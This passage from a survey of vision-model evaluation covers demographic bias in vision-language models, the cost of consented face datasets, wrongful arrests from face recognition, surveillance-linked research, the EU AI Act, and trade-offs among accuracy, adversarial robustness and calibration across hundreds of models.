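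BLIP-2, which answers questions about images in text, often gave reasons such as "because she is a woman" when asked why someone was likeable. When asked neutral questions about people's jobs, it sometimes answered "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief", in patterns that followed stereotypes about gender and ancestry. When asked what crime a person had committed, which an ordinary portrait cannot show, it gave toxic replies more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use the pronoun "he".

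### What consent costs

The team collected 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each, and published 10,318 of them. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform added about $450,000, bringing the total to roughly $74 per published image, excluding the researchers' time. Some CLIP models were trained on 400 million web images. Collecting that many at $10.75 each would cost $4.3 billion, so paying for consent is feasible for a test set but not yet for training on that scale.

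FHIBE has other limits. Its subjects tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the picture, which probably makes the tasks easier than they are on web photographs. Nearly 45% of the images come from Africa and only 4.4% from Europe. All the subjects are adults, so researchers cannot use FHIBE to study the high false match rates that NIST found for children. The dataset is also too small to measure rare false matches within a group, because a group of ten people forms only 45 pairs, while a false match rate of 0.00003 means one error in about 33,000 comparisons.

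Good pay also attracted fraud. Some people apparently submitted pictures of others, and the team removed 3,848 suspicious images. It then checked 400 of the remaining subjects by hand and found 14 of them online, so about 3.5% of the remaining subjects may be doubtful too. The removed images more often showed older and lighter-skinned people, so removing them made the set less balanced.

### Judging strangers by their faces

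A model may answer questions that no photograph can settle, and comparing error rates between groups can miss this more basic fault. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight vision-language models on 1,505 faces, using 69 questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Some questions supplied the facts, such as that a candidate met every requirement, and the model only had to follow them. Others asked whether the person looked like a criminal or was in pain, and the correct answer was "cannot tell".

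The table shows five of the eight models. An adverse answer is one that disadvantages the person, such as "suspect". The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of adverse answers. An unsupported label is any answer other than "cannot tell" to certain questions about roles or status that cannot be answered from the picture.

| Model | Sound answers | Gap in adverse answers | Unsupported labels | Free-text answers flagged as biased |
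|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 0.4 points | 5.4% | 12.2% |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 0.3 points | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 0.2 points | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 1.2 points | 31.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 21.9% | 6.2 points | 99.0% | 14.6% |

Llama 3.2 Vision gave an unsupported label 99% of the time, and this rate differed between groups by only 0.7 points. The model treats groups almost equally by this measure, but only because it labels nearly everyone based on their face. The models also did worse in areas where mistakes are more dangerous. On average, 82.2% of their answers about hiring were sound, compared with 60.0% for law and 56.5% for healthcare, where fewer of the questions included the facts.

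Khazaie and colleagues warn that a small gap in percentage points can be a large ratio. On the healthcare questions, InternVL3 gave adverse answers 0.9% of the time for Black people and 0.1% of the time for Asian people, a gap of 0.8 points but a ratio of nine. This ratio is unreliable because it depends on about one adverse answer out of 1,026 for Asian people (171 faces, each with six healthcare questions that had an adverse option). One more adverse answer would have halved the ratio. The study reports no confidence intervals.

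The free-text scores should also be read with caution. Another language model flagged the text, and some questions invited the models to name features that might create a mistaken impression of danger. A model that described a stereotype in order to reject it could have scored worse than one that avoided the subject. Seven of the eight models are fairly small open ones, and a cropped face with a single question is far from a real hiring decision, in which the model would probably see a CV too.

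## Societal impact of deployed vision systems

The societal impact of a vision system is the difference it makes to people's lives compared with what would have happened without it. A face matcher with very unequal error rates harms nobody until somebody installs it and acts on its output. It is therefore doubtful whether impact is a property of a model at all, since a tester can measure corruption robustness using only the model and a set of images, but cannot measure impact that way.

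### Model or use?

Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that most questions about safety make no sense without a specified context. Their examples concern language models. A phishing email can read exactly like an honest one because the harmful part is the web page it links to, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and say that their argument is weaker for bias and accidents than for misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements in either direction, since some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it.

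Philosophers have had much the same dispute about bridges and guns. Joseph Pitt argues that if an object contained values, people could find them in it, but the plans of a bridge contain only measurements. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller responds with the example of the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. According to a well-known account, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses, to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Miller uses it to derive a test. Under this test, an object embodies a value if it has physical features that a value-laden function requires and nothing else reasonably justifies those features.

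An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes David Morrow's argument that technology can cause harm even when people have decent motives. Technology makes some actions easier, so people do them more often, and the combined effect can be bad. For instance, industrial fishing gear makes it easier for many fishermen to empty a sea that none of them wanted to empty.

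### One matcher in a phone and at a stadium

A matcher might have a false match rate of one in a million and recognise 90% of the people it should. In a phone, it compares whoever is holding the phone with the owner. A thief who gets five attempts has at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of unlocking it, and an owner it fails to recognise can type a passcode.

If the police connect the same matcher to cameras outside a stadium and compare 50,000 visitors with a watchlist of 2,000 people, it makes 100 million comparisons and raises about 100 false alerts. If 20 people on the list attend, the matcher finds 18 of them, so about 85% of the alerts point to the wrong person. The matcher has the same weights at the stadium as in the phone, so no test of it alone could show the difference in impact. So far the example supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

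In practice, though, the two matchers would probably differ. A phone's owner holds the camera at arm's length and looks into it, while the stadium system has to recognise distant, blurred and half-turned faces from above and search a long list quickly. A phone doesn't need training on overhead footage or a fast search index, so by Miller's test a developer who adds both has built in the identification of people who are not cooperating. The test gives a less clear answer for other features, such as tolerance of a turned head, which is useful both in a crowd and to somebody unlocking a phone in bed.

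Release terms also affect how a face matcher is used. A company that runs its matcher only on its own phones controls its uses, but if the weights can be downloaded, anyone can connect them to a street camera. Morrow's argument then applies, because a shopkeeper who would never pay a guard to memorise 2,000 faces may well buy software that compares every customer with them.

The first argument is right that nobody can calculate a model's impact from its weights. But developers are still responsible, because their choices about design, data and release make some uses much more likely than others.

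### Wrongful arrests in the United States

*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* (Lauren Yu and Nathan Freed Wessler, American Civil Liberties Union, April 2026) names 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested between February 2019 and August 2025 after false face recognition results. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, reports at least nine documented cases by March 2026.

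The 14 wrongful arrests on the ACLU's list are a minimum. The list leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is suing a detective in Florence, Kentucky, over his arrest in 2024. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when somebody presented the fraudulent cheque. The full number of wrongful arrests is unknown because the police have to disclose so little, according to OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025).

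A New York police spokesman disputed that the force had made false arrests based on facial recognition matches, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*, although one of the 14 arrests took place in New York. Such cases are difficult partly because it is hard to decide what caused an arrest when an officer or a witness has confirmed the match.

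Most of the 14 are Black. This fits the higher false match rates that NIST measured for some groups, but it could also reflect whose photographs are in police galleries and whom the police search for. The list is too short to separate these causes.

### From a bank's camera to six months in jail

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. Yu and Wessler describe how this led to the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland.

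An investigator at the bank sent a picture of the suspect from security footage to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph. The investigator told the Montgomery County police that the identification came from face recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. The police in the other two counties learned only that somebody had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case, so a single software result looked like two separate pieces of evidence.

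The detectives compared the photographs and thought the two women looked alike. They did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, although her social media posts carried Oklahoma locations. They also did not follow up a name on one of the fraudulent cheques, although the name had no connection to the accounts. They then applied for arrest warrants without telling the court about the face search. In June 2021, guards at a military base found the warrants when Williams arrived with her daughter to deliver food. She spent six months in jail and lost her job before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

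The detectives' comparison was the only check on the software, and it was much weaker than it seemed. If an officer would mistake one stranger in 100,000 for the suspect, a strong resemblance is good evidence against someone found through a neighbour's tip. But a gallery of 10 million people contains about 100 such lookalikes, and a face search is designed to put them at the top, whether or not the culprit is in the gallery.

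Witnesses have the same problem. In at least seven of the 14 cases, the police put the person the search had returned in a photo line-up with faces that looked less like the suspect. The Federation of American Scientists adds that software often compares faces better than people do and makes its mistakes on the difficult pairs, so a human reviewer may be unable to correct them.

Evidence that does not depend on the face would have been a better check on the face recognition matches in two wrongful arrests. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant. New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to somebody else.

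A match score measures similarity, not the chance that the person is the culprit, so a high score is no substitute for such evidence. In Jacksonville Beach, Florida, facial recognition software reported a "93 percent match" for a man whom police arrested nine months after the incident, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Prosecutors filed no charges.

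Written warnings have not prevented these mistakes. Under Orlando police policy, a search result is only a lead, not probable cause for arrest. Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice group, reports that officers there still put Beau Burgess in a line-up based on a decades-old mugshot, and a hotel employee picked him out. The officers may have followed the letter of the policy, since they obtained a second identification.

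### Rite Aid

From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. False matches led staff to confront customers, order some out of the shop and, in one case, search an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years. The order also requires it to delete the images it collected and any algorithms built from them.

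The Federation of American Scientists attributes the harm partly to poor photographs and untrained staff. Rite Aid also installed the system mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods, and false alerts were more common in shops serving mostly Black and Asian communities. The effects of unequal exposure and unequal error rates multiply. If members of one group pass the cameras three times as often as members of another and have twice the false match rate, they each get six times as many false alerts. With equal error rates, they would still get three times as many.

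### Do vision papers lead to surveillance?

If research makes some uses more likely, what companies do with it should show this. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) looks for evidence in patents. According to Nature Asia's press release (2025), the researchers analysed more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

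404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* describes a preprint study of papers and the patents that cite them. The researchers read 100 papers and 100 citing patents by hand and recorded what kind of data each one extracted. They used a program to search the rest for a list of surveillance words. In the sample they read by hand, 90% of papers and 86% of patents extracted data about people. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. The researchers also found that papers often call people "objects", which makes the surveillance uses harder to notice.

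With a sample of 100, the 90% figure could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, so sampling error is less of a problem than the coding. Extracting data about people is a much broader category than surveillance, and includes software that helps a car avoid pedestrians. Luca Soldaini, one of the researchers, replies that such cars collect pictures of people without their consent, and that the police have asked for the footage. This shows that a system built for safety can later serve surveillance, but not that surveillance is its purpose or main effect.

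The word search has its own weakness, since patents often list many possible uses that nobody builds. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, so if the conference grew, that number would have risen even with a constant share of surveillance work.

The share of computer vision research that counts as surveillance depends heavily on the definition. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, counted only papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned one of six tasks, such as face recognition, crowd counting or recognising the same person on different cameras. About 14,000 of 260,000 vision papers (5.5%) from 2015 to 2019 qualified, and the share was fairly stable over that period. They call their count conservative because it leaves out general methods such as object detection, which also work on people. But the count is generous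 in one respect, because it includes work on detecting masks and photographs held up to a camera, a security measure that protects passport gates against impostors.

In a statement from Trinity College Dublin, Abeba Birhane, who worked on the *Nature* study, contrasts its results with the common belief that only a small part of the field is harmful. But the 90% and 5.5% figures mostly measure different things. The 90% is close to the share of research that could help somebody watch people, while the 5.5% is close to the share that openly addresses a task used for watching them. Neither figure measures how many people have been watched.

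### Crimes solved and children found

The Federation of American Scientists also collects figures on the benefits of face recognition. New York police made 2,878 arrests as a result of face recognition in their first five years of using it. London's Metropolitan Police reports that mounted cameras helped it make 100 arrests, including that of a kidnapping suspect. Police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children.

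These numbers are far larger than 14, but a ratio between them would be meaningless because the 14 are the publicly known wrongful arrests in a whole country, while the 2,878 are all the arrests of this kind in one city, including any wrongful ones. Arrests also don't always lead to convictions, and nobody knows how many of the suspects the police would have found anyway. The wrongful arrests are better documented as individual cases, with names and often court records, although most of the accounts come from the ACLU, which campaigns against police use of the technology. Neither side has the data needed to resolve the question, such as the share of crimes solved in similar districts with and without face recognition.

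The missing children are a stronger case because identifying a child is much closer to the benefit itself. A false match also does less harm there, provided somebody confirms the child's identity with the family.

The evidence that face recognition helps people is best for everyday uses. An estimated 131 million Americans use it daily, for example to unlock phones or banking apps. Tests under cooperative conditions resemble these uses fairly closely. Unlike people scanned by street cameras, users can usually turn the feature off if they find it useless, so their continued use is some evidence that it helps them.

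### How to assess impact

Organisations carry out an impact assessment before they deploy a system. For the stadium cameras, the police would state the purpose, list who passes the cameras, estimate the number of false alerts (about 100) and their consequences, and compare alternatives such as more stewards. They would also decide who checks an alert and how a wrongly stopped visitor can complain. The weakness of such an assessment is that the organisation that wants the system usually writes it, and relies on guesses about how its own staff will behave.

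Field trials replace some guesses about error rates with measurements. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* reports that the UK Border Force tried live face recognition on the ferry route between Dublin and Holyhead in February 2026, scanning thousands of faces. Staff in such a trial can count false alerts by checking the identity of everyone the system flags. Nobody knows which wanted people the system missed, so to measure misses, testers can add volunteers to the watchlist and have them walk past the cameras. Even then, a short trial with attentive staff may show better results than years of routine use.

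The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has one entry for the Kentucky case and a single entry for wrongful arrests by several police forces, so the number of entries is not the number of victims. Such records can show how systems fail but not how often, because they miss unreported cases and do not include how many times the systems were used.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents in which AI of any kind affected children. It found that most of the harm came from the setting, the institution or deliberate misuse rather than from the model alone, and concludes that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm. A collection of incidents cannot include harms that a better model prevented, so it probably understates the benefit of model testing.

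A benchmark score cannot replace these methods because it covers only one of the factors that determine impact. If a new algorithm halves the share of searches that give a false lead, but its good reputation leads the police to search ten times as often, they will get five times as many false leads. In Detroit, by contrast, the police cut their searches by 91% after three wrongful arrests and a legal settlement, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). If the remaining searches are similar to the earlier ones, false leads have also fallen by about 91%, with no change to the algorithm.

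### The law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates how AI is used. Since February 2025 it has prohibited the police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places. Police may still do so to find missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes, but only if national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons, and systems that use biometric data to deduce traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation.

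One prohibition applies to how a product is made, and bars anyone from building or expanding a face recognition database by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. It reflects the argument that a design can make a harmful use likely, because a database of everyone's face has few purposes other than identifying people who never agreed to it.

The Act does not ban searching recorded footage, as in Williams's case, but classifies it as high-risk. It exempts systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as those that unlock phones. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their developers must declare the accuracy in the instructions. The Act lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality among the threats to address, but sets no minimum scores. Some public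 bodies and companies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system.

For remote identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt the police. Two officers shown the same lookalike may easily make the same mistake, so this rule would be stronger if one of them had to check something other than the face.

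None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The prohibitions remain in force.

American rules on police use of face recognition vary by place. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions ban it altogether, according to Yu and Wessler. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams, another of the 14, bars officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up, and Indiana has passed a similar law. ID Tech reports that in November 2026 the federal judge in Osorio's case wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling lets the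 lawsuit continue but does not decide it.

In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. The force's rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court also found that the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient and that it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. In December 2025, the government began consulting on a specific legal framework for police use of the technology.

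## Measuring several dimensions together, and what counts as a trade-off

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems assume that one model can be accurate, robust and secure at once. Researchers often warn that such aims conflict and that developers must accept a trade-off. But people use "trade-off" for three different claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

### Correlations, side effects and impossibilities

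Sometimes "trade-off" means that existing models that score higher on one dimension tend to score lower on another. To establish this correlation, testers have to run the same tests on a large and varied collection of models. The result helps a buyer choose among those models, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if a developer changed one of them, because the models also differ in age, size, training data and much else.

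Other people use "trade-off" to mean a side effect, where a defence improves one score but worsens another. Showing this requires pairs of models that differ only in the defence, and enough pairs to rule out chance. The side effect may disappear with a better defence or more training data.

The strongest claim about a trade-off is that no model, including any not yet built, can have both properties. Tests cannot establish this, because the next model might be an exception. The claim needs a proof, which holds only for the data and definitions it assumes. The best-known proof shows a trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness on a simple artificial task.

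Two scores can be positively correlated across models even if it is impossible to maximize both. Suppose accuracy and robust accuracy could never add up to more than 150%. A model with 60% accuracy and 10% robust accuracy is far below that limit, and so is a better model with 75% and 40%. Developers could keep raising both scores for years before they had to give up some of one to improve the other.

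### 326 models and nine measures

Hesse and colleagues tested 326 public ImageNet models on nine measures, providing unusually broad evidence on correlations and side effects. The measures are accuracy; robustness to attack, to corruption and to a change of domain; calibration error; balance across object classes; reliance on the object rather than the background; preference for shape over texture; and size. Size is the number of weights, which stands in for how much computation a model needs. None of the measures concerns privacy, so the study cannot show whether any design choice makes a model leak its training images.

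To measure robustness to attack, they ran one attack that takes a single gradient step and another that takes ten, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They combined the two results into one score. Like their other robustness scores, it is relative to clean accuracy, so 0.12 means that roughly 12% of a model's correct answers stay correct under attack.

To look for side effects of a change, the study compared groups of models that differ mainly in that one respect. The table gives the averages before and after some of these changes. Self-supervised pretraining first trains the backbone on images without labels. B-cos changes a network's arithmetic to make its decisions easier to explain.

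| Change | Pairs | Accuracy | Robustness to attack | Robustness to corruption | Out-of-domain robustness | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 |
| Self-supervised pretraining, then full fine-tuning | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
| Vision-language model in place of a classifier | 24 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |
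| B-cos | 12 | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.58 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.46 | 0.0033 → 0.0115 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images but raises it on images altered by an attacker. Out of 1,000 clean images, an ordinary model classifies 820 correctly on average, and an adversarially trained model 740. If an attacker alters all of them, the ordinary model classifies about 100 correctly and the adversarially trained model about 385. If every mistake is equally serious, the adversarially trained model is the better choice only when an attacker alters more than about 22% of the images.

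The other effects of adversarial training are less certain. Hesse and colleagues conclude that it improves out-of-domain robustness, but the rise from 0.60 to 0.63 is not significant even at their loosest threshold, p < 0.2. In absolute terms, accuracy on out-of-domain images falls from about 49% to 47% after adversarial training, so a user would probably see no benefit.

These are also existing models that various teams trained for their own purposes, so the models in a pair can differ in more than the change under study. The results also depend on which pairs are chosen. Earlier work had found that adversarial training improves calibration, and Hesse and colleagues reproduced this with a few older convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image. But across their 11 more varied pairs, adversarial training was weakly associated with worse calibration.

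### Why the correlation is positive

Across all 326 models, accuracy and robustness to attack rise together. Their rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on the two measures, is 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. This does not contradict the side effect of adversarial training, as four of the models show. ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and Swin-B, a transformer, from 2021. (Transformers relate different parts of an image to one another directly.)

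| Model | Accuracy | Robustness to attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Swin-B, ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Swin-B, adversarial training | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Adversarial training raises robustness and lowers accuracy within each design. But Swin-B, the newer design, beats ResNet-50 on both measures when the two are trained the same way, and also when only Swin-B is adversarially trained. The 11 adversarially trained models in the matched comparison make up only about 3% of the collection, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between weak and strong designs.

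Most of the other desirable properties also improve together. Larger models tend to score better on everything except calibration, so the most consistent trade-off in this collection is that higher quality requires more computation.

A correlation can change with the choice of models. An earlier study had found that models more robust to attack are also more robust to corruption. Hesse and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.65 on a similar set of models, but 0.01 on their full collection, where the correlation is positive among transformers and negative among convolutional networks. The negative correlation appears only in networks trained on the standard ImageNet set, not in those trained on a larger version. Depending on which models they pick, testers could therefore find that models more robust to attack are less robust to corruptions such as fog, that they are more robust to them,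 or that there is no clear relationship.

### A gain that disappears under a better attack

One result in the study seems to show a gain without a trade-off. A training recipe called A1, which passes over the training images 600 times, raised robustness to attack from 0.12 to 0.47 across 19 designs. It used no attacked images, and average accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.80. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe moves the boundaries between classes further from the training images.

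In an appendix, they repeated the test with AutoAttack. The A1 models scored 0.05, their ordinary counterparts 0.03, and adversarially trained models 0.68. The simpler attacks had therefore missed most of the harmful changes to the A1 models' inputs. The adversarially trained models had scored only 0.52 against those simpler attacks. AutoAttack is stronger, so their score could hardly have risen at the same budget. The AutoAttack test presumably used a smaller one, such as the 4/255 that is standard for ImageNet. If so, the result is even stronger evidence against the A1 models, because they failed against smaller changes than those they had seemed to resist.

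Training length is probably not the main reason, because a version of the recipe with only 100 passes already scored 0.32 on the simple attacks and 0.05 on AutoAttack. The A1 models also have strangely low robustness to corruption such as fog, 0.06 on average. So do some models with ordinary training, such as RegNetY-4GF, which scores 0.02 although slightly smaller and larger versions of the same design score 0.55 and 0.57. A difference in training recipe or in how the testers prepared the images might explain this, and both are worth checking before attributing the low corruption scores to long training.

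Hesse and colleagues write that almost none of their conclusions would differ under AutoAttack. The direction of A1 does hold, since 0.05 is still significantly above 0.03, but a developer who chose the recipe for security would gain almost nothing. The apparent gain from self-supervised pretraining, from 0.16 to 0.24, disappears under AutoAttack, with 0.07 both before and after. Hesse and colleagues prefer the simpler attacks because AutoAttack pushes nearly all ordinary models below 0.1, which leaves little to compare. That is a fair reason to use simpler attacks when ranking ordinary models, but the near-total failure of these models under AutoAttack is also the most important fact about their security.

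The correlation with accuracy is still positive under the other attack. But it means less there, because the average score is 0.04 and it mostly reflects differences among models that all fail.

### One score for everything

To rank models across all nine measures, Hesse and colleagues propose a score called QUBA, for Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy:

QUBA = (1 / Σ_i w_i) · Σ_i w_i · (s_i − μ_i) / σ_i.

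Here s_i is the model's result on measure i, and μ_i and σ_i are the average and standard deviation of that measure across the collection, calculated without the top and bottom 10% of models. Calibration error and size count negatively. The weight w_i is 1 for accuracy, calibration, class balance and size, 1/3 for each kind of robustness, and 1/2 each for reliance on the object and preference for shape. The weights add up to 6. A model with a QUBA score of 1 is, on weighted average, one standard deviation better than the typical model.

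An average lets a strength pay for a failure. Take a model two standard deviations above average on accuracy, two below on robustness to attack, and average on everything else. Its score is

(1 × 2 − 1/3 × 2) / 6 ≈ 0.22,

which is better than average. The real scale is even more forgiving. Robustness to attack has an average of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.11, so two standard deviations below average would be −0.03, which no model can score. A model that gets every attacked image wrong is only 1.7 standard deviations below average and loses about 0.1 QUBA points. An extra 1.7 percentage points of clean accuracy makes up for it.

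This happens in the actual ranking. BiTM-ResNet101x1, a convolutional network, has a higher QUBA score than the adversarially trained Swin-B (0.33 versus 0.28), even though it keeps about 2% of its correct answers under the simple attacks and Swin-B keeps 59%.

An extreme result on one or two measures can also give an otherwise good model a low overall score. SigLIP2-L/16, a vision-language model, is better than average on accuracy, all three kinds of robustness, class balance, reliance on the object and preference for shape. It still comes last of the 326 models, with a score of −3.45, because it has a high calibration error and 882 million weights, compared with an average of 55 million.

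Hesse and colleagues checked the ranking by recomputing the averages and standard deviations from random sets of 100 models, and the rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.97. This check doesn't cover the choice of tests, which matters far more. When they replaced the simple attacks with AutoAttack, adversarially trained models took all of the top five places, although robustness to attack counts for only an eighteenth of the total weight. Nearly every ordinary model scores close to zero on AutoAttack, so the standard deviation shrinks to 0.03 and a robust model ends up more than 20 standard deviations above average.

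### Minimum thresholds and Pareto fronts

A buyer can instead set a minimum for each measure, discard every model that misses one, and choose among the rest. A high score on one measure then can't make up for a failure on another. The drawback is that someone has to justify each minimum, and a model that falls just below one is rejected however good it is otherwise. If the minimums are too strict, no model is left.

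One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the models that no other model dominates, so finding it requires neither minimums nor importance values. The table applies this to six models from the study, with robustness measured by the simple attacks.

| Model | Accuracy | Robustness to attack | Calibration error | Weights, millions | QUBA |
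|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B/14 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.0039 | 87 | 1.08 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.0023 | 88 | 0.96 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.0011 | 90 | 0.74 |
| ConvNeXt-B, adversarial training | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.0069 | 89 | 0.36 |
| Swin-B, adversarial training | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.0083 | 88 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.0021 | 25 | −0.31 |

On accuracy and robustness alone, the Pareto front consists of EVA02-B/14, ConvNeXtV2-B and the adversarially trained Swin-B. A buyer who expects attacks might require a model to keep at least half of its correct answers under attack. Only the two adversarially trained models meet this requirement. Swin-B is the better of the two on both measures, although it has the second-lowest QUBA score in the table.

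The Pareto front becomes less useful as measures are added. Adding calibration error puts DINOv2-B and the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B on the front, and adding size puts ResNet-50, the smallest model, there too. All six models are then on the front, so it no longer rules any out. Being on the front also doesn't show that a model is safe, since ResNet-50 is there with almost no robustness to attack. For a security-critical system, it makes sense to apply the minimum requirements before looking at a front or an average.

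### Video models and the effect of size

Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of comparison to video in *VMDT* and, unlike Hesse and colleagues, included privacy. They tested seven models that generate videos from text and 19 that answer questions about videos. The table shows what they measured for those 19 models and how the results changed with model size.

| Dimension | Test | Larger models |
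|---|---|---|
| Safety | How often the model produces harmful content when asked about harmful videos | No trend |
| Hallucination | Accuracy on questions about a video, some of them misleading | Better |
| Fairness | Stereotypes and unequal treatment by gender, race and age | Worse |
| Privacy | How precisely the model can tell where somebody filmed a drive | Worse |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy lost when an attacker alters the video slightly | Better |

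The average score over the five dimensions, out of 100, ranged from 65.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 72.7 for InternVL2.5-78B. Among the video generators, it ranged from 55.7 for CogVideoX-5B to 70.1 for Luma. No model was best on all five dimensions. The averages again obscure large differences on individual dimensions. Of two generators, Nova Reel produced harmful content in 10% of the safety tests and Pika in 40%, but Pika did much better on hallucination, with 63.0% accuracy against Nova Reel's 45.9%.

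The privacy test measures a model's ability to guess locations. As with face search, a more capable model therefore tends to get a worse privacy score unless the developer also trains it to withhold locations. This can make the table look like evidence of a trade-off between hallucination and privacy. The correlation between model size and the precision of location guesses was 0.54 across the 19 models, so size accounts for only about 30% of the variation in precision.

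Potter and colleagues tested only the video generators for memorised training data, a test that comes closer to the privacy that differential privacy protects. They found little copying, though one generator, VideoCrafter2, sometimes reproduced watermarks from its training videos. The "privacy" scores of the two kinds of model therefore measure different things.

The fairness result is also more mixed than the table suggests. Larger models showed stronger stereotypes about gender and age, but they were less likely to sacrifice historical accuracy for diversity, such as by changing the race of historical figures. Potter and colleagues call this a trade-off. In the terms used here, it is a correlation across existing models, which does not show that reducing stereotypes makes a model less historically accurate.

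The improvement in adversarial robustness is somewhat better evidence that size itself helps, because it also appears among models of the same family, which usually share much of their design and training. However, the testers made the altered videos by attacking three other models. Attacking each tested model directly would probably lower the scores, and might lower those of the large models most, because they start with the highest accuracy. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trends may not hold for current ones.

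### A map of defences and risks

Neither study explains why a defence against one problem should affect another. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) offer an explanation in *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, covering seven defences and eight risks. The defences are adversarial training, removing outliers from the training data, two ways to prove model theft, differential privacy, training the model to treat groups equally, and explaining the model's outputs. The risks are evasion, poisoning, model theft, unequal treatment and four kinds of privacy attack, including membership inference. For each combination, they note whether the defence raises or lowers the risk, or whether the effect has yet to be studied.

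They conjecture that overfitting and memorisation cause the side effects. They measure overfitting by the gap between accuracy on the training data and on new data, and memorisation of an image x with label y by

P[f(x) = y, trained with the example] − P[f(x) = y, trained without it],

where the probabilities are over repeated training runs. If a model recognises an odd photograph of a frog in 95% of runs with that photograph in the training set and 15% of runs without it, the memorisation is 0.8.

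The two can occur separately. A model can do worse on new images because they are noisier, without depending on any single training image. It can also do well on new images while depending heavily on a few unusual training images near the boundary between two classes.

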